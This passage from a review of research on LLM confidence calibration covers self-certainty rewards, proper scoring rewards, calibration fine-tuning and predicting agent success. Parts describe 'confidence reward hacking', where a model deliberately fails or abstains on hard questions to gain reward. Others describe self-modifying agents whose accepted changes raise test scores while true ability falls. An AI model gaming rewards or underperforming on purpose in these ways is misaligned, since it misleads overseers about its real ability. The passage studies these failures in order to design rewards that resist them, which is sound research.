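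Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested two ways of combining rewards for self-certainty and correct answers. An equal mix scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. One training pass rewarding self-certainty followed by one rewarding correct answers scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes rewarding correct answers. That difference is 14 problems out of 500 and could be due to chance.

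*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) keeps the model as its own judge but makes smaller updates when the judge's confidence is low. It multiplies a question-quality score by two confidence ratings, one for that score and one for the judgement of the answer. In one example, 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94 gives an update at 67% of full strength. This protects against errors made with low confidence, but a wrong judgement with 94% confidence would have the same weight as a right one.

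He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions instead, on puzzles that require combining numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. Rewarding the model based on these checks produced higher accuracy than a reward based on entropy. The reward's agreement with the true result dipped around the 200th update, then recovered to above 50%. The method also depended on the prompt, as the base model succeeded with only one of the two wordings they tried.

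Early stopping is simpler, but someone has to notice when accuracy starts to fall, which may happen while the reward is still rising. He et al. define a "Model Collapse Step" as the update at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Measuring this step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training, so it could help developers choose a model.

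The paper presents this measure as needing no correct answers, but calculates the accuracy of the rewards by comparing them with correct ones. The measure also marks the end of the collapse, which is too late to decide when to stop training. A small set of questions with known answers would show the decline earlier, and would take much less work to prepare than an answer key for all the training data.

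### Choosing examples without training

Confidence can also guide a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B solved geometry problems with diagrams over four rounds. Each model's prompt carried forward the examples the model had been most confident about in one version, and the examples it had got right in the other.

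The two versions showed no measurable difference in accuracy, calibration or confidence on wrong answers. The models differed much more in their average confidence on wrong answers, which was 0.70 for Claude and 0.94 for Pixtral, although they were about equally accurate. Seeing correct examples never reduced this confidence.

The test showed no form of Goodhart's law, but it put little optimization pressure on the measure. The model's weights stayed the same, and the model was 94% confident even in its wrong answers, so its confidence was a weak basis for selecting examples. The examples may also have had little effect however they were selected. A third version of the test with randomly chosen examples could check this.

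*Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu et al., 2026) reports competitive results in mathematics from a similar loop, which selects answers by majority vote and low entropy. The two findings are compatible, because a loop can improve answers even if choosing them by correctness would have worked just as well.

### Agents that approve their own changes

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code and keep a change if it raises their score on a set of test tasks. They optimize this score as Intuitor optimizes certainty. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted change can raise the score while the agent's true ability falls. Here the score is the number of tasks the agent solves within a time limit, and true ability is the number it would solve with unlimited time.

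Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, four of them within the time limit. After a change, it can solve five within the limit and can no longer solve the others at all. Its measured score rises from 4 to 5, so it keeps the change, but its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This is closest to regressional Goodhart, because selecting for the measured score also selects for the gap between that score and the goal. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is deceptive. It shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common, and a test with a longer time limit could reveal it.

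*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) looks for the effect in practice. Over six runs, the changes an agent accepted raised its score by 0.6 percentage points on the tasks used to approve them, but its score on 60 new tasks fell by 4.9 points. The paper attributes this to selection, which would make it regressional Goodhart. If most proposed changes were harmful and a few passed by luck, the agent could get worse even though every change it accepted looked like an improvement.

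The result is consistent with regressional Goodhart but does not establish it, because the changes could be noise. The paper argues that noise could not produce opposite changes of this size, but the gain is close to zero, and a five-point loss is not unusual in samples this small when scores are around 20% to 40%.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes checking such an agent's self-reports against logs, its actual tools and the results of hidden tasks. One of its measures is the share of testable claims that are verified. An agent that selected its own changes by this measure could raise its score by making only safe claims, so the hidden tasks would still be necessary.

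## Training a model to state accurate confidence

Rewarding a model for certainty encourages overconfidence. Rewarding it for correct answers can have a similar effect, because the reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by writing "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common training methods therefore encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty.

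Rewarding a model only for whether its answer is right also gives it no reason to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions, then asked for its confidence. It got 63.0% of the answers right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.53 before training, so calibration improved on HotpotQA, probably just because the model got more answers right. On six tests outside its training, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

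Training on human preferences is another possible cause of overconfidence. Developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. If it gives higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right, the model being trained will learn to sound confident. Damani and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. To counter this, Leng and colleagues included stated confidence in the reward model's training.

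### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse on average than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence target. The contractors' cut-off, L / (R + L), applies here too, with R = 1 and L = t/(1 − t). It equals t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t.

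At t = 0.75, the charge is 3. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a charge of 2 for this target, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the instructions for each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the target, so one model could do best at every level of caution. If the penalty is fixed and the instructions don't mention it, training teaches only one level of caution.

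Training a model to follow a changing confidence target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who put the target in the prompt but found that the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to it.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Damani and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence with every answer, and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward:

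reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

A model with a 0.6 chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6. If it states 0.95, its average reward falls by 0.35² = 0.1225, to 0.2375. A model that states its true chance p of being correct receives p² on average, so it can still increase its reward by answering correctly more often. Raising that chance from 0.6 to 0.7 raises its average reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

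The reward needs the correctness term. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model that honestly stated a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. It could get a perfect 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0%.

For the HotpotQA experiment, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant articles from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained on 20,000 examples. The table compares the results with a separate classifier, also built from Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict when the ordinarily trained model was right.

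| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six new tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and the model's confidence also became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This discrimination carried over almost completely to the new tests, but calibration did not, and an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

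In a second experiment, on mathematics, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of problem and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before this training lowered ECE further, to 0.08 and 0.18, but also reduced accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

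The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained without that reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

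Damani and colleagues also ran a check similar to the debate experiment. If a model gives several different answers to one question and at most one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. After training with the calibration reward, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but still above 100% on unfamiliar tests.

### Giving up on hard questions

A model can also make its confidence accurate by deliberately answering wrongly, or abstaining, and stating low confidence, because this earns more reward than an honest attempt. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The hacking is selective if the model does this on some questions, typically hard ones, and keeps trying on the rest.

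Whether this pays depends on how heavily the reward weighs the error in confidence. If a factor k multiplies the squared error, an honest attempt earns on average

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² on average. For any p above 0, this is more than the 0 the model earns by deliberately failing, which it can do by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With k = 2, the average is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On a question with a 30% chance, an honest attempt would average −0.12, so the model does better by deliberately failing. On a question with an 80% chance, an honest attempt would average 0.48, so the model does better by trying. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared error, trying is better only when p is above about 65%.

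Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA with articles removed. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
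| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty reduced the model's correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, compared with rewarding correct answers only. A model that gives up when it is unlikely to be right would produce this pattern.

On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with k = 2 gave up almost completely. It solved practically none of the easy problems, while the model rewarded only for correct answers solved 53.1% of them. Many of those problems were probably worth attempting with accurate confidence, but a model that is still overconfident gets a lower reward for trying. If it states 95% confidence on a problem it has a 60% chance of solving, its average reward with k = 2 is −0.125, which is worse than the reward for giving up.

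The same problem can arise with k = 1, which may be why the search agent that Xuan and colleagues trained with this reward seemed to abandon most of its questions. An overconfident model could instead lower its stated confidence. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues saw such a collapse.

Tan and colleagues set out three conditions for a reward that does not encourage this behaviour:

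- Higher confidence increases the reward for a correct answer and reduces the reward for a wrong one.
- Stating the true chance earns the most on average.
- The average reward for an honest attempt rises with the chance of being right.

They also show how to derive such rewards from penalties for wrong answers. A stated confidence of 70% can be treated as answering at every target below 70% and abstaining at every target above it. Averaging the scores over all targets gives a reward that meets the conditions, at least in a weak form. If the weight on target t is 2(1 − t), the reward for an answer with confidence q is 1 − (1 − q)² when it is correct and −q² when it is wrong, which is the reward Damani and colleagues use.

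The rewards that met the conditions mostly resisted hacking. They included k = 1 and variants that penalise overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence. A logarithmic penalty multiplied by about 0.19 also resisted hacking, although it meets the conditions only for probabilities above about 0.5%.

The main exception is a reward that gives every target equal weight. It meets all the conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%, 20 points lower than with a reward for correct answers only. Rewards that fail the conditions did not always cause harm. With k = 2, accuracy was almost unchanged on the original HotpotQA and on BigMath, another mathematics set. The conditions describe which behavior eventually earns the most reward, and a small model may not learn that behavior.

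Some operators would be happy with a model that writes "Unknown" when its chance of being right is below 50%, and a penalty of 1 for errors would teach it to do so. But a reward with k = 2 gives a deliberately wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance. This reward also leads the model to withhold answers that could be useful if it honestly reported 30% confidence in them. Tan and colleagues count abstentions as wrong and leave open when a model should abstain.

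### Confidence that hardly varies

Even a well-designed reward can only teach a model about the confidence levels it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open reasoning models before any calibration training. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and its stated confidence clustered at the same few high values whether its answers were right or wrong.

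Reinforcement learning makes a confidence value more likely if it earns more than the model's average, but the strength of this push is proportional to how often the model already states that value:

push towards a value = probability of stating it × (its average reward − overall average reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence 99 times in 100 and 30% once. If the reward counts only squared error, stating 30% gets an average reward of −0.21 and stating 95% gets −0.63. The push towards stating 30% is how often the model states it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the model's overall average. Although 30% gets a much better reward, the push is only 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.0042 because the model rarely states it. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.211 = 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

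Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The failure was only partial, because AUROC averaged over eight mathematics tests was higher after training (0.82) than before (0.72).

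CalibSFT teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence percentages before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the percentage of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, or 40%, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones get 20%. The average target across all 50 answers is still 40%.

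Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers, so it does not learn to repeat its mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
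| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Calibration reward only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On other subjects, CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking its answers, while adding the reward made it better than before. CalibSFT also reduced average ECE and increased average AUROC with each of the four other training methods the researchers tried. CalibSFT needs questions whose answers a computer can check, and 50 attempts at each would take a lot of compute if every attempt were a long agent run.

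### Training confidence on the outcome of a run

Learning from every step of a run can make this training more efficient. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Qwen2.5-7B estimates at each step how likely the run is to succeed. Once the run ends, the reward for each estimate is 1 minus its squared error, so one success or failure can train dozens of estimates. A separate reward for success ensures that the agent doesn't gain by failing deliberately, for the same reason as in the reward of Damani and colleagues.

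In one version of the experiment, the model learned from recorded runs without acting. About 1,000 steps from 200 to 372 runs were enough to train it for each of three environments.

| AUROC on recorded runs | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
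| WebShop (shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent did. But the agent had also learned something beyond these two factors. With their influence removed, its AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 in the three environments, compared with about 0.5 before training.

Six confidence rewards, including one that is not a proper scoring rule, produced similar AUROCs on WebShop. The choice of reward mattered much more in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, where a model could fail on purpose. A model learning from recorded runs cannot do this because the outcomes are already fixed.

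The other version trained a live agent on ALFWorld over 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks, for a total of 2,880 runs. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, partly because failed runs last longer.

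Part of the remaining error probably came from an extra reward for avoiding extreme percentages. With the weight the study used, a model whose true chance of being right is 10% earns the most reward by stating about 21%. The two versions with this extra reward had an expected calibration error of about 0.11, while the two that instead rewarded variation between estimates had about 0.05.

The agent's early estimates also became more informative after training. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training, and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%, so it did not improve its forecasts by failing more often.

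Most of the improvement was in recognising which tasks were hard. For telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, which is no clear gain. Such an agent could help an operator decide which tasks to pass on, but would be less useful for deciding which of several attempts to stop. Early within-task forecasts did improve on TextWorld, where the researcher repeated the training from scratch. The study did not test whether an agent trained in one environment makes good forecasts in another.

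### Predicting success from features of the run

Operators who cannot retrain an agent can fit a separate formula to its runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It ignores the agent's stated confidence and uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote throughout the run. From these, it calculates 48 features of four kinds:

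- how the probabilities change from step to step
- how much they vary within a step
- their values at the first and last steps
- the number and length of the steps

A logistic regression then combines the features:

estimated chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

The x values are the features, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to runs with known outcomes. A reduced version sets many of the weights to zero. The method has few weights to fit, so it needs little data. On factual questions from SimpleQA, it had lower and steadier error than neural networks when both were trained on 100 to 400 runs.

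The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence on SimpleQA, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Stated confidence → HTC | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

On HLE, nearly all the gain came from correcting the scale, which ordinary recalibration of the stated confidence might also have achieved. Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with a simple recalibration method, temperature scaling of the word probabilities, which still had an ECE of about 0.43 on HLE. But temperature scaling normally only moves a probability towards 50%, so it can't correct the confidence of an agent that almost always fails. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

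The researchers also fitted the formula on one set of tasks and applied it to another without further training. The table compares the results with those from fitting the formula directly on the new tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions, and GAIA of assistant tasks that require planning and tools.

| Fitted on → used on | ECE: fitted directly | ECE: transferred | AUROC: fitted directly | AUROC: transferred |
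|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Seven sets → GAIA | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

The formula transferred well between similar kinds of question. When transferred from MMLU-Pro to HLE, it ranked runs as well as a formula fitted to HLE directly, but its estimates were about 50 points off. An operator could probably correct the estimates with a modest number of results from the new tasks. On GAIA, the transferred formula had the better ECE, but its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from stating 50% confidence every time.

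The two approaches suit different situations.

| | Training on outcomes | HTC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with known outcomes | 200 to 372 recorded runs, or 2,880 live ones | 100 to 400 in the small-data tests |
| Access needed | Ability to retrain the model | Word probabilities |
| Estimates tested | During the run | After the run |
| Tested on new kinds of task without retraining | No | Yes, with mixed results |

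Their AUROCs are not comparable, because the agents and tasks were different. If the approaches are combined, an HTC formula fitted before the model is trained on outcomes would probably need refitting. In the recorded-run experiments, that training made the model's word probabilities much more concentrated, and greater concentration then tended to accompany failure on TextWorld and WebShop.

Operators with access to a model's internal activity may do better than HTC. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* compares HTC with two methods that use this activity, testing three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. One method averages the activity at the end of each action over the run and fits a linear probe to the average. It had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, such as 0.842 against 0.743 for the largest model on database tasks.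 In the ninth, the other method, which measures how the activity changes during the run, did better than HTC.

HTC sometimes had a lower ECE than the probe, but a much cruder method, which recalibrated the average word probability, often had the lowest ECE. For one model on Python tasks, that method had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, so it was hardly more informative than a constant forecast.
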